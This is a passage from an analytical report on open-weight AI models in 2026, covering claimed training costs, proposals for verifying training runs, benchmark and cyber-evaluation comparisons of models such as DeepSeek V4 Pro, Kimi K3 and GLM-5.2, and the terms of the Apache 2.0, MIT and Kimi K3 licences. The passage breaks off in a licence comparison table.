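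Some of the other costs can be estimated. Arcee's technology chief, Lucas Atkins, told Interconnects that two smaller models, Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini, took a little over 30 days and about 45 days on 512 H200s. That is about 920,000 GPU-hours, or $3.7 million at $4 an hour. Thirteen people worked on the models every day, and six months of their time adds $2 million at an assumed $300,000 a year each. That leaves $14.3 million, or at most $8.80 per B300-hour, since some of the money also went to data, storage and post-training. At the H200 rate of $4 an hour, the 33-day run would cost $6.5 million. The run therefore probably cost between $6.5 million and $14 million, though a long contract could have lowered the price.

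The chip-hours can be checked against the model's size and training data. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) gives 17 trillion training tokens. With 13 billion active parameters, the run needed about 6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion, or 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Over those hours, each chip averaged 227 trillion operations per second, which is about 10 percent of a B300's 16-bit peak of roughly 2,250 trillion, or at most 12 percent with attention included. DeepSeek and Meta averaged around 340 trillion on chips with less than half that peak speed.

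SK Telecom's A.X K2 is a closer comparison because it was trained on B200s, which have about the same 16-bit peak as Trinity's chips. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives 33 billion active parameters, 8.2 trillion pre-training tokens and a planned 70 days on 512 chips. That implies about 524 trillion operations per second per chip, more than twice Trinity's speed.

Trinity's low speed has plausible causes. The B300s were brand new and kept failing until firmware updates arrived, and some early versions of the training software did not fully support them. Sirovatka's slides, *Trinity Large & torchtitan* (2026), also describe a software upgrade that reduced the speed by 10 percent. The slides give the token count as 20 trillion instead of 17 trillion, probably because DatologyAI, which prepared the data, supplied 20 trillion tokens and Arcee used only part of them. Outsiders who relied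 on the slides would overestimate the training compute by 18 percent.

Failed starts are a larger uncertainty. Sirovatka and colleagues write that all three Trinity models finished training without a loss spike. But Atkins said that during the first ten days of the large run, after about a trillion tokens, the routing of tokens to experts collapsed. Arcee then changed several things at once, including the method for balancing the experts. Lockwood had already guessed from the design changes that some runs had failed. If the 33 days exclude those ten, the total is about 490,000 GPU-hours higher. If the 33 days include them, the successful part took 23 days and each chip ran at 326 trillion operations per second, a more ordinary speed.

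Making the training data also took compute. DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens with other models, mostly by rewriting web pages. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with 8 billion active parameters would have needed about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of Trinity's own training compute. Arcee's total includes what it paid for data, but that may be less than the data cost to make, since DatologyAI also benefits when a model trained on its product does well.

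The GPU-hours are "consistent", although ten days could be missing. The $20 million figure is "asserted", because Arcee has published no accounts to support it. Nvidia repeats the chip count in a case study, but it made the chips and uses Trinity to advertise them.

### Olmo 3: paying for elapsed time

Ai2 released Olmo 3, whose largest version is a dense model with 32 billion parameters, in November 2025. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, put the cost at $2.75 million. Unusually, they counted all 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model, rather than adding up the hours of the successful runs. They multiplied that time by the 1,024 H100s set aside for the project, at $2 an hour each.

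This method includes costs that a table of final runs can omit. When fine-tuning, Ai2 did not know which learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) would work best, so it tried four at once, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. It then spent another 12 hours on evaluation and merging. A developer who reported only the winning run would count a quarter of the chip-hours used for training. The reinforcement learning took about five days, at least one of which Ai2 lost to unstable hardware or software.

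Ettinger and colleagues also report the speed of undisturbed pre-training, 1,960 tokens per second per chip. This makes it possible to separate the ideal run from the real one:

| What the total covers | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 trillion tokens at the undisturbed speed | 779,000 | $1.56 million |
| The same tokens, with crashes and slow stretches | 977,000 | $1.95 million |
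| All 56 days on 1,024 chips | 1,376,000 | $2.75 million |
| With extra reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 | 1,489,000 | $2.98 million |

Crashes and other engineering problems lengthened pre-training by about a quarter. The $2.75 million is 76 percent above the ideal figure for pre-training, and a developer could honestly have published either. The $2.75 million is slightly too high in one respect, because the run used only half of the chips for the first nine and a half days. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists $2.75 million for Olmo 3.1, but that version had another 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 chips, which the last row adds.

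Even the elapsed time excludes the research behind the recipe, which Ai2 developed on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer and then applied quickly to the large one. Ettinger and colleagues say that substantial new research ideas could have extended the timeline considerably.

Ai2 released the training text, the code for each stage, the logs and all the intermediate checkpoints. An outsider can rent a group of H100s, run the code for an hour and see whether it reaches 1,960 tokens per second. They can also load a checkpoint, train it on the text that came next and compare the result with the following checkpoint. Repeating one percent of pre-training would take about 7,800 GPU-hours and cost about $16,000. The crashes are harder to confirm, since only Ai2's logs record them.

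Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the full 32-billion-parameter run, though outside researchers do use the Olmo designs at a smaller scale. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix training data, trained thousands of models based on the earlier Olmo 2, most with 100 million parameters or fewer. Such work doesn't test the cost of Olmo 3. The $2.75 million is "consistent", and outsiders could confirm most of it without paying for a complete run.

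Olmo 3.1's reasoning version was trained on about a sixth as many tokens as Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B. It nearly matches Qwen on AIME 2024, at 80.6 against 80.8 percent, but trails by 10 points on GPQA's science questions. Its fine-tuning data also includes synthetic reasoning examples, so full disclosure of the data does not mean that Ai2 paid for everything that went into the model.

### Puro-2B: a complete recipe for $6,890

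Luo and colleagues trained Puro-2B, a dense model with about 2 billion parameters, on Nvidia's RTX 5090 consumer graphics cards. They used 24 cards for the first 439 billion tokens and 96 cards for another 960 billion. Training took 17.6 days and 22,514 GPU-hours in total, which costs $6,890 at about $0.31 per GPU-hour.

The hours closely match the model's size and token count. At six operations per parameter per token, training on 1.4 trillion tokens takes 1.7 × 10²² FLOP. Dividing that by the hours gives 207 trillion operations per second per card. Luo and colleagues measured 238 trillion in the first phase and 192 trillion in the second, which average 204 trillion when weighted by hours.

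They put utilisation in the first phase at 73 percent, far above the usual 30 to 50. They measure this against a peak speed that combines the cards' 8-bit and 16-bit speeds, weighted by how much work the cards did in each. Nvidia limits this card to half its possible speed for the kind of arithmetic used in training. A slower card spends less time waiting for data, which probably helps explain the high utilisation.

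The price is harder to compare with others. Nvidia's licence terms restrict renting out these cards, so no public price is widely available. Luo and colleagues therefore estimated one by spreading the cost of their own hardware and electricity over five years, and say some private providers confirmed similar prices. For the A100 and H200, they used public rental prices, which include the platform's profit. On these figures, a dollar buys 2.7 times as much 8-bit computation on an RTX 5090 as on an H200. If an H200 cost $2 an hour instead of $4, that ratio would fall to about 1.4.

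The $6,890 covers one run of the finished recipe. Luo and colleagues say this excludes data preparation, experiments, failed runs, post-training, evaluation, staff, storage and networking. They call it a "narrowly defined marginal accelerator cost" and warn against reading it as the cost of developing the model. Yanfu, an investment firm, provided computing time for the project.

Luo and colleagues also derived a cost law, which relates the money spent on a run to the resulting model's quality. Each run started from the checkpoint at the end of the $1,840 first phase and continued for a different number of tokens, in random order. They averaged each model's scores on 15 benchmarks and fitted a curve of average score against total cost. The curve reaches the level of Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B at about $4,400, and an actual run at that price beat it.

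The $6,890 version improved the second phase by presenting the higher-rated text from each source later in training, and the researchers then averaged the parameters of six late checkpoints. According to the curve, the simpler recipe would cost about $16,500, or 2.4 times as much, to reach the same score. That figure is extrapolated, because the simpler recipe's full run used the same 960 billion tokens and also cost about $6,890.

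Luo and colleagues released the data, code, settings and ten versions of the model, but not the details of their changes to Nvidia's software. The changes let cards in different machines exchange data directly, which more than doubled the communication speed in a test on 24 cards. They say the licence terms prevent them from publishing the details. Anyone else can use the standard software, but the run will be slower.

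| Claim | What the developer released | What the figure covers | Likely cost of repeating the run | Evidence grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large, $20 million | Weights, a checkpoint from mid-training and a technical report | Four models, with staff and data | $6.5 million to $14 million | Hours consistent, total asserted |
| Olmo 3, $2.75 million | Weights, data, code, logs and checkpoints | 56 days of a 1,024-chip cluster | $2 million to $2.75 million | Consistent, and partly checkable for thousands of dollars |
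| Puro-2B, $6,890 | Weights, data, code and checkpoints, without one software change | The finished pre-training run | About $7,000 with similar cards | Consistent, and cheap to confirm |

### Why a 2-billion-parameter run says little about the frontier

DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took about 200 times as much compute as Puro-2B's, and buying more graphics cards would not be enough to close the gap. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory. V3's parameters alone would fill 21 of these cards at 8 bits per parameter, and training needs several times that space for the running totals used to calculate each parameter's adjustments. The cards also lack the fast links that data-centre chips use to exchange results. Puro-2B's training speed per card fell by 19 percent when it moved from 24 cards to 96, mainly because the cards spent more time synchronising. V3 was trained on 2,048 chips, which had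 to exchange far more data.

Luo and colleagues varied only the amount of second-phase training, so their law predicts how the performance of this 2-billion-parameter model would change with spending. They present it as a tool for laboratories with small budgets and don't claim that it holds for larger models.

The target was also old. Alibaba released Qwen2 in 2024, and if the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls fourfold each year, as Amodei guesses, matching it two years later costs one-sixteenth as much. A team at the frontier also has to find out for itself what works, while training models so large that each mistake is expensive. Puro-2B is good evidence that universities can now afford to study pre-training, which is what its developers set out to show.

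### Why larger claims resist an audit

Outsiders must rely on the developer for whatever the weights do not reveal, and disclosure is patchy. The table of training inputs in *Buy versus Build an LLM* has many gaps. It lists tokens but no chip-hours for Kimi K2, and 2.1 million H100-hours but no tokens for gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 5 billion active parameters. At V3's speed per chip, those hours would be enough for 86 trillion tokens, which is implausibly many. OpenAI presumably spent much of the time on other stages, such as reinforcement learning, or ran the chips more slowly, but there isn't enough information in the table to tell which.

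Compute totals can leave out discarded runs even when researchers have no reason to hide them. *DataComp-LM* (2024), an academic project on training data, logged 859,000 H100-hours but estimated the true total at 1.2 million, because it had not tracked everything, including some failed runs. *LinMix* reports about 34,000 GPU-hours of experiments and estimates 51,000 for the whole project, including preliminary work and failed jobs. In both cases the full total is 40 to 50 percent above the initial figure. These full totals are the developers' own estimates, so even an auditor with complete copies of their records would not find an exact number.

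A claim of greater efficiency also depends on the older method used as the baseline, which outsiders may not know. Moonshot's claimed 2.5-fold gain for Kimi K3 has this weakness. Luo and colleagues make a similar claim for 8-bit training. They report that it ran 1.36 times as fast as 16-bit training, but that the loss in quality was equivalent to wasting 2 percent of the compute, which left a gain of about 1.34 times. Others can test that claim by running the published code in both formats. A developer can also exaggerate a gain by choosing a poorly tuned baseline, and only someone who has the baseline can notice.

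The dollar cost of a training run depends on the assumed hourly GPU rate, even when the number of hours is agreed. Olmo 3's 1.376 million GPU-hours cost $2.1 million at $1.50 each and $5.5 million at $4. Comparisons between developers are therefore more reliable in GPU-hours on a named chip, or in FLOP, than in dollars.

The training data may contain work that someone else paid for. SK Telecom generated new training text for A.X K2 partly with stronger open models, and the cost of training those models does not appear in A.X K2's compute budget. An auditor would have to trace where the text came from, which is harder than counting tokens. Purchased data leaves an invoice, but a developer that copied answers from a competitor's model may have no record it is willing to show.

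Repeating the training run would settle some of this, but few organisations would spend $5 million to check a competitor's cost claim. Even a successful repeat would show only that the final recipe works at the stated cost, not how many recipes the developer tried first.

### Checking a run by repeating part of it

Researchers have proposed a cheaper test, called proof-of-learning, in which the developer keeps records that let someone else repeat small parts of a run:

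1. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's parameters, along with the settings and the exact order of the data.
2. It publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each record at the time. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the contents, but it no longer matches if anyone changes them later.
3. After the run, a verifier picks some of the intervals at random and asks for the records.
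4. The verifier repeats the training in each interval and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint.

The test is cheap because a few random intervals are usually enough to expose a large fraud:

Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − false share of intervals)^(number of intervals checked)

If a developer divides its run into 1,000 intervals and invents 10 percent of them, a verifier who checks 22 has a 90 percent chance of finding at least one invented interval. For a run like V3's pre-training, repeating 22 intervals would take about 59,000 GPU-hours and cost $117,000, compared with $5.3 million for repeating the whole run. Olmo 3's published checkpoints and data already allow a similar test, although Ai2 did not design them to guard against a dishonest developer.

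Proof-of-learning shows that a particular computation produced the model. A claim of low total cost also implies that little other computation took place, and the records of a successful run don't show the failed ones. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, addressed the same problem in order to check whether countries and companies obey rules on large training runs. Under this proposal, chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the parameters they are working on. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and ask the owner to match each fingerprint to a declared run. Tracking chip sales would make it harder to keep a second, undeclared cluster. The same system could reveal experiments that a developer had left out of a cost claim.

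None of this is ready for routine use on a frontier model. Chips add numbers in slightly different orders from one run to the next, and the rounding errors grow, so repeating an honest run rarely gives exactly the same result. A verifier has to allow some difference, and researchers have exploited that allowance to forge records that passed early versions of the test. Storage is also a burden, since one complete checkpoint of V3 takes about 5 terabytes at 8 bytes per parameter, and 1,000 take about 5 petabytes. The verifier also needs a cluster large enough to hold the model, and access to data that the developer may regard as its most valuable secret.

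Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat than pre-training, because the model generates its own training examples and may interact with outside software that has since changed. Shavit's proposal also needs secure logging on the chips and inspectors whom both sides accept. Until these are in place, it is easier to audit a developer's total spending than to verify a single training run.

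## DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3: testing the claim of frontier performance

A low training cost matters only if the model is as good as its developer claims. Anyone can test an open-weight model, yet estimates from 2026 put the best ones anywhere from two to ten months behind the best closed models. Most of that spread comes from the choice of tests and the method for converting scores into months of lag.

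### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind or eight

DeepSeek released V4 Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, in April 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) compared DeepSeek's reported results with those from its own tests. In DeepSeek's results, V4 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. In CAISI's tests, it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

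CAISI used nine benchmarks, or fixed sets of test tasks, from five domains:

| Domain | Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified, repairs to real code | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software | PortBench, rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
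| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |

Opus 4.6 beats V4 Pro by 14 to 17 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. On the other six tests, V4 Pro leads by an average of 0.7 points. DeepSeek's report features none of the three tests with a large gap, so its claim of parity is fairly accurate for the tests it chose.

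CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before it had the results, so it could not have picked the ones where V4 Pro did badly. It ran the model with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's GPQA-Diamond score, which makes a faulty installation unlikely. The cyber score is less certain because CAISI estimated it from a sample of the challenges, but the gaps are just as large on the two private tests, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The claim that V4 Pro matches Opus 4.6 in general ability is "contradicted".

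### Turning nine scores into one

CAISI combines the tests using item response theory, a method originally developed for human exams. It assigns each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and finds the values that best fit all the results:

Chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI then puts the abilities on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a 95 percent margin of 27 or 28 points. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed 76 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 93 percent.

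The five domains count equally, so the one abstract reasoning test carries as much weight as the three mathematics tests together. V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 4.8 points on a plain average of the nine percentages, and by 7.7 points when scores are averaged within each domain first. Both methods are defensible, but neither suits someone who mainly needs a model for mathematics.

### CAISI's stake in the result

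The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* warned that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". The agency belongs to a government that restricts chip sales to China, and its chart shows Chinese models falling further behind. The Decoder contrasted that chart with the Intelligence Index, a composite score from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which showed a roughly constant gap. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave V4 Pro 52 points, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 54 and GPT-5.5 60.

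The objection does little to weaken the finding that V4 Pro was well behind. ARC-AGI-2 comes from the independent ARC Prize Foundation. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, also found V4 Pro behind on cyber tasks. PortBench is harder to defend because CAISI wrote it, keeps it private and had published only a short description.

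The critics have a better case on the trend. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) placed that model, released in June, level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months compared with eight for V4 Pro. Part of this improvement may come from the choice of tests, because CAISI left abstract reasoning out of the GLM-5.2 assessment. On PortBench and SWE-Bench Verified, the scores of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro are within each other's margins of error.

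### Kimi K3 and the cyber tests

On the day Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned that early benchmarks and demonstrations might overstate how reliably K3 handled real work.

A week later, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of K3's hacking ability. Their first test, ExploitBench, uses 41 security flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a flawed version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It earns points for milestones, from triggering a crash to running arbitrary code on the target.

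The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the more exact ExploitBench percentages behind the table's first row.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
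|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws where the model could run any code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the two most capable US models did so six and seven times. K3's successful attempt reached step 32, and its other nine averaged only about step 15.

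The assessment's charts show 95 percent confidence intervals, and a standard calculation gives their approximate width for the small counts. Zero successes in 41 tries is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9 percent, still far below the leaders' 49 percent. One success in ten is compatible with a rate from 0.3 to 45 percent, and seven in ten with a rate from 35 to 93 percent. K3 is clearly weaker at building complete exploits, but ten attempts are too few to measure how often it can finish the network attack.

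Such intervals account for random variation, but not for changes in how testers run the model. Two weeks before the joint assessment, CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, with a margin of 0.9. The joint assessment put it at 24.4 percent. That three-point difference is small compared with K3's 44-point distance from the leaders, but it is more than a third of K3's lead over GLM-5.2.

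UK AISI and CAISI call the results preliminary. They could run only some tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3 before releasing the weights, so their estimate of its overall cyber ability comes from ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure maximum ability, and customers don't get those versions. The results don't show how good K3 is at other work. The Decoder suggested that distillation from Claude could produce this mixture of strong general scores and weak hacking.

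### One model, five lags

GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026, and testers have matched it to closed models in several ways. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) identifies the earliest closed model that scored at least as high on the Intelligence Index. The two government institutes compared performance on their own tests.

| Measure | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
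| Intelligence Index, version 4.1 (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Combined cyber score (CAISI) | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Combined score across domains (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| "The Last Ones" (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

The model and its release date are the same in every row, so the lag doubles only because the tests and scoring differ. Some weaknesses seem to appear only in long tasks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of the network attack and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan.

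AISI's headline figure of a four-to-seven-month lag covers both GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, but it fits V4 Pro less well. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On "The Last Ones", a network simulation, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was about seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when new. V4 Pro's lag on that test was therefore probably longer than seven months. AISI gives the network simulations less weight because it has fewer of them.

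### How Epoch AI arrives at four months

Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. For each day in that period, it did the following:

1. It took the best open-weight model available.
2. It looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better.
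3. It counted the days since then.

The average lag of four months depends on how Epoch AI defines "significantly." It recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and treated an open model as level with an older leader if the open model came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the resamples. If the open model must instead have the higher score, the average lag grows to six months.

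The size of the lag also depends on the date it is counted from. Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scores 151.6 on the index, between GPT-5 (150.0, released in August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released in November 2025). If GPT-5 led until Gemini 3 Pro replaced it, K2.6 would have been the best model in the world until that November, which puts it five months behind the frontier. Counting from the release of GPT-5, which was almost as good as K2.6, gives a lag of more than eight months. CAISI used this second method for V4 Pro.

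Epoch AI also gives the gap in points, which avoids the problem of dates. The best open model was on average 8 points behind, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, a gain that took OpenAI eight and a half months. Epoch AI previously measured a gap of three months, or about 7 points, for January 2023 to October 2025, so the gap may have grown slightly or not at all.

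All these figures measure catching up that has already happened, so they can't show how long open models will need to match today's best closed ones. AISI warns of this for cyber in particular. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had measured, and the speed at which GLM-5.2 caught up with older models does not predict how soon an open model will repeat those jumps.

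### Public tests and private ones

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. The model can then score well by reproducing memorized answers. A developer can also tune a model towards a particular test without using its questions, by training on many similar tasks and keeping whatever raises the score. Private tests guard against contamination and make this kind of tuning harder.

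*How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the people who run the private benchmark WeirdML, estimated how much difference this makes. They collected results from nine public and eight private benchmarks. They set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones 4.3 months later, in January 2025.

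The researchers found that in 2026 open models lagged closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure agrees with CAISI's eight months for V4 Pro and makes it harder to attribute that finding to politics, but it may be somewhat too high. To keep their questions secret, some testers run open models through outside hosting companies, whose installations can have faults that lower the scores. OpenAI had access to part of the private benchmark FrontierMath, and testing through companies' own servers exposed some ARC-AGI questions, so closed models may have had an unfair advantage on tests meant to be free of contamination. The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.7 make many of the decisions about which comparisons to count, and reviewed those decisions afterwards.

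Z.ai's claims for GLM-5.2 show the same pattern as DeepSeek's for V4 Pro. The company said the model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a private benchmark, CAISI measured 41.7 percent for GLM-5.2 and 60.7 percent for Opus 4.8, and found GLM-5.2 significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

Some public tests have also become so easy that they no longer separate the models. On OTIS-AIME-2025, GLM-5.2 scores 98.6 percent and Opus 4.8 scores 97.1, a difference of less than one problem out of 30. Z.ai supplied a mathematics prompt with a few lines of formatting instructions, and without it GLM-5.2's scores on such tests fell by 5 to 10 percent, more than the gap between the two models.

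### Effort, tokens and price

Testers also have to decide how much a reasoning model may write. CAISI ran V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 at their "max" setting and GPT-5.5 at "xhigh". On the longer tasks, it limited the number of weighted tokens each model could use. An output token counts in full, a new input token counts as 23 percent of one, and input adds another 2 percent each time the model rereads it. This limit favours models that reach the answer in fewer words.

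Token limits don't explain every gap. When AISI raised the limit on short cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, using a slightly larger set of tasks, the open models still matched the same closed ones. AISI thinks its results slightly understate what open models can do, because it did not tune its setup for them.

A comparison at equal token limits also leaves out large differences in price. At the developers' list prices, a full attempt at "The Last Ones" cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus run, a tester could give V4 Pro 71 attempts. The extra attempts could close part of the gap, but only on tasks V4 Pro has some chance of solving.

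The saving depends heavily on the comparison. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model of similar ability, counting only tasks that both solved. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher across the seven. Open weights do not guarantee a low price. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Kimi K3 used 21 percent fewer output tokens than K2.6 on the Intelligence Index, but Moonshot had raised the price of output from $4 to $15 per million tokens, so output for the same work cost about three times as much. K3 cost $0.94 per task, compared with $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.04 for V4 Pro.

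### The best open models in October 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, on 23 October 2026. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, against 44 for K3. That put it fourth among all models, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, previously the leading open-weight model. Moonshot promised to release the weights on 4 November, so K3.1 Pro was still a closed model when it was tested.

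The scores are probably on version 4.3 of the index, which Artificial Analysis introduced in September. They cannot be compared with scores from earlier versions. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on version 4.1 in June, while K3, which beat it on both cyber tests, scores only 44 on the newer scale.

K3.1 Pro's gains over K3 are very uneven in Artificial Analysis's own tests:

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
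|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, tasks on a command line | 13% | 67% |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA, software security | 58% | 95% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 47% | 52% |
| SciCode, scientific programming | 59% | 61% |
| CritPt, physics problems | 23% | 25% |

A jump of 54 points in three months could mean that K3.1 Pro is much better at long tasks with software tools, or that Moonshot trained it closely for tests of this type. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, almost level with Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 percent. On Terminal-Bench Science, a related test with scientific tasks, it reports 38.1 percent for K3.1 Pro, against 63.3 for Opus 5.5 and 68.1 for GPT-6 Astra. The skill evidently does not carry over completely, and a private test such as PortBench would help to show how far it does.

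In two other measurements from the same autumn, open models lagged further behind closed models than the Intelligence Index ranking might suggest. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index in mid-October, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. On a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, open models were about seven months behind. Epoch AI published both results before K3.1 Pro appeared.

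## Inkling and Kimi K3: what Apache 2.0 permits and how it affects competition

Whether a company can build a business on an open-weight model depends on the model's licence. Inkling and Kimi K3 launched a day apart in July 2026 with very different terms. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling on 15 July under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone sell access to the model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 under its own licence, which requires most hosting companies to make a deal with Moonshot first.

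### Apache 2.0 clause by clause

Apache 2.0 dates from 2004 and contains nothing about AI. Its full text is in SPDX's catalogue of software licences, under *Apache License 2.0*.

The copyright clause gives every recipient a perpetual, worldwide, free and irrevocable right to copy, change and distribute the work and license it to others. Thinking Machines could remove Inkling from its page or release its next model on stricter terms, but it could not withdraw these rights from people who already have Inkling.

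In a separate clause, each contributor licenses recipients to use any of its patents that its contribution necessarily infringes. If Thinking Machines held a patent on the way Inkling sends tokens to experts, for example, it could not sue people for running the model. The clause does not cover anyone else's patents. A user who sues, claiming that the model infringes a patent, loses the patent licence but keeps the copyright licence.

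Anyone who distributes copies must include the licence, mark the files they changed and keep the existing copyright and attribution notices. If the original came with a NOTICE file, they must reproduce the attributions in it. They may put their own terms on their modifications, so a company can fine-tune Inkling and sell the result under a closed licence. A host that runs the model on its own servers and sends customers only the answers does not distribute a copy, so these duties do not apply.

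The licence gives no right to use the developer's trademarks, except to describe where the work came from. It also excludes all warranties, including any assurance that the work does not infringe others' rights. A reseller may offer its own warranty but must then cover any resulting claims against the original developers. The law firm Cooley warns in *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) that companies running open models themselves may lack the protection that many hosted services offer against claims over infringing, inaccurate or discriminatory outputs.

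Apache 2.0 does not restrict what people use a model for, so the licence does not forbid using Inkling for fraud or surveillance, though laws may. Many licences written for specific models do restrict use. For example, Meta's Llama licence bars people from using Llama to train competing models, according to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*.

### Inkling's second set of terms

Thinking Machines Lab also published a separate list of forbidden uses, the *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026). Under its terms, anyone who downloads or uses the weights agrees to the policy, which also covers modified versions. It forbids uses involving weapons and malicious code, and some uses that may be legal, such as fully automated decisions about a person's job, housing or insurance. The company can change the policy at any time.

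These terms are hard to reconcile with an irrevocable licence that does not limit use. A user complained on the model's Hugging Face discussion page that Thinking Machines should either announce the extra terms more clearly, such as in a NOTICE file, or drop the Apache label. A NOTICE file would not solve the problem, because under Apache 2.0 its contents are for information only and cannot change the licence.

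Another user published a copy, *Inkling - Independent Apache 2.0 Mirror*, with the full licence text and a statement that the use policy is not a condition of downloading it. The mirror's operator found only the Apache label in the original repository, with no licence file. Yuskeselieva argues in *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* that such a label does not itself grant rights, and that a user without the licence text may struggle to prove permission. It is unclear which of Inkling's two sets of terms would prevail in court. Thinking Machines would probably find it harder to enforce the use policy against someone who got the model from the mirror and never saw the policy.

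### MIT and the Kimi K3 licence

The MIT licence, which DeepSeek used for R1, is much shorter than Apache 2.0. Moonshot used its wording for Kimi K2 in 2025 and added one condition, which ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* reproduces. Very large commercial products had to display the name "Kimi K2". For K3, Moonshot AI kept most of the MIT wording and the branding rule, and added a rule for hosts:

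| | Apache 2.0 | MIT | Kimi K3 licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit patent licence | Yes, until the user sues over patents in the work | No | No |
| Explicitly irrevocable | Yes | No | No |
| Duties when passing on copies | Include the licence and notices, mark changed files | Include the notice | Include the notice |
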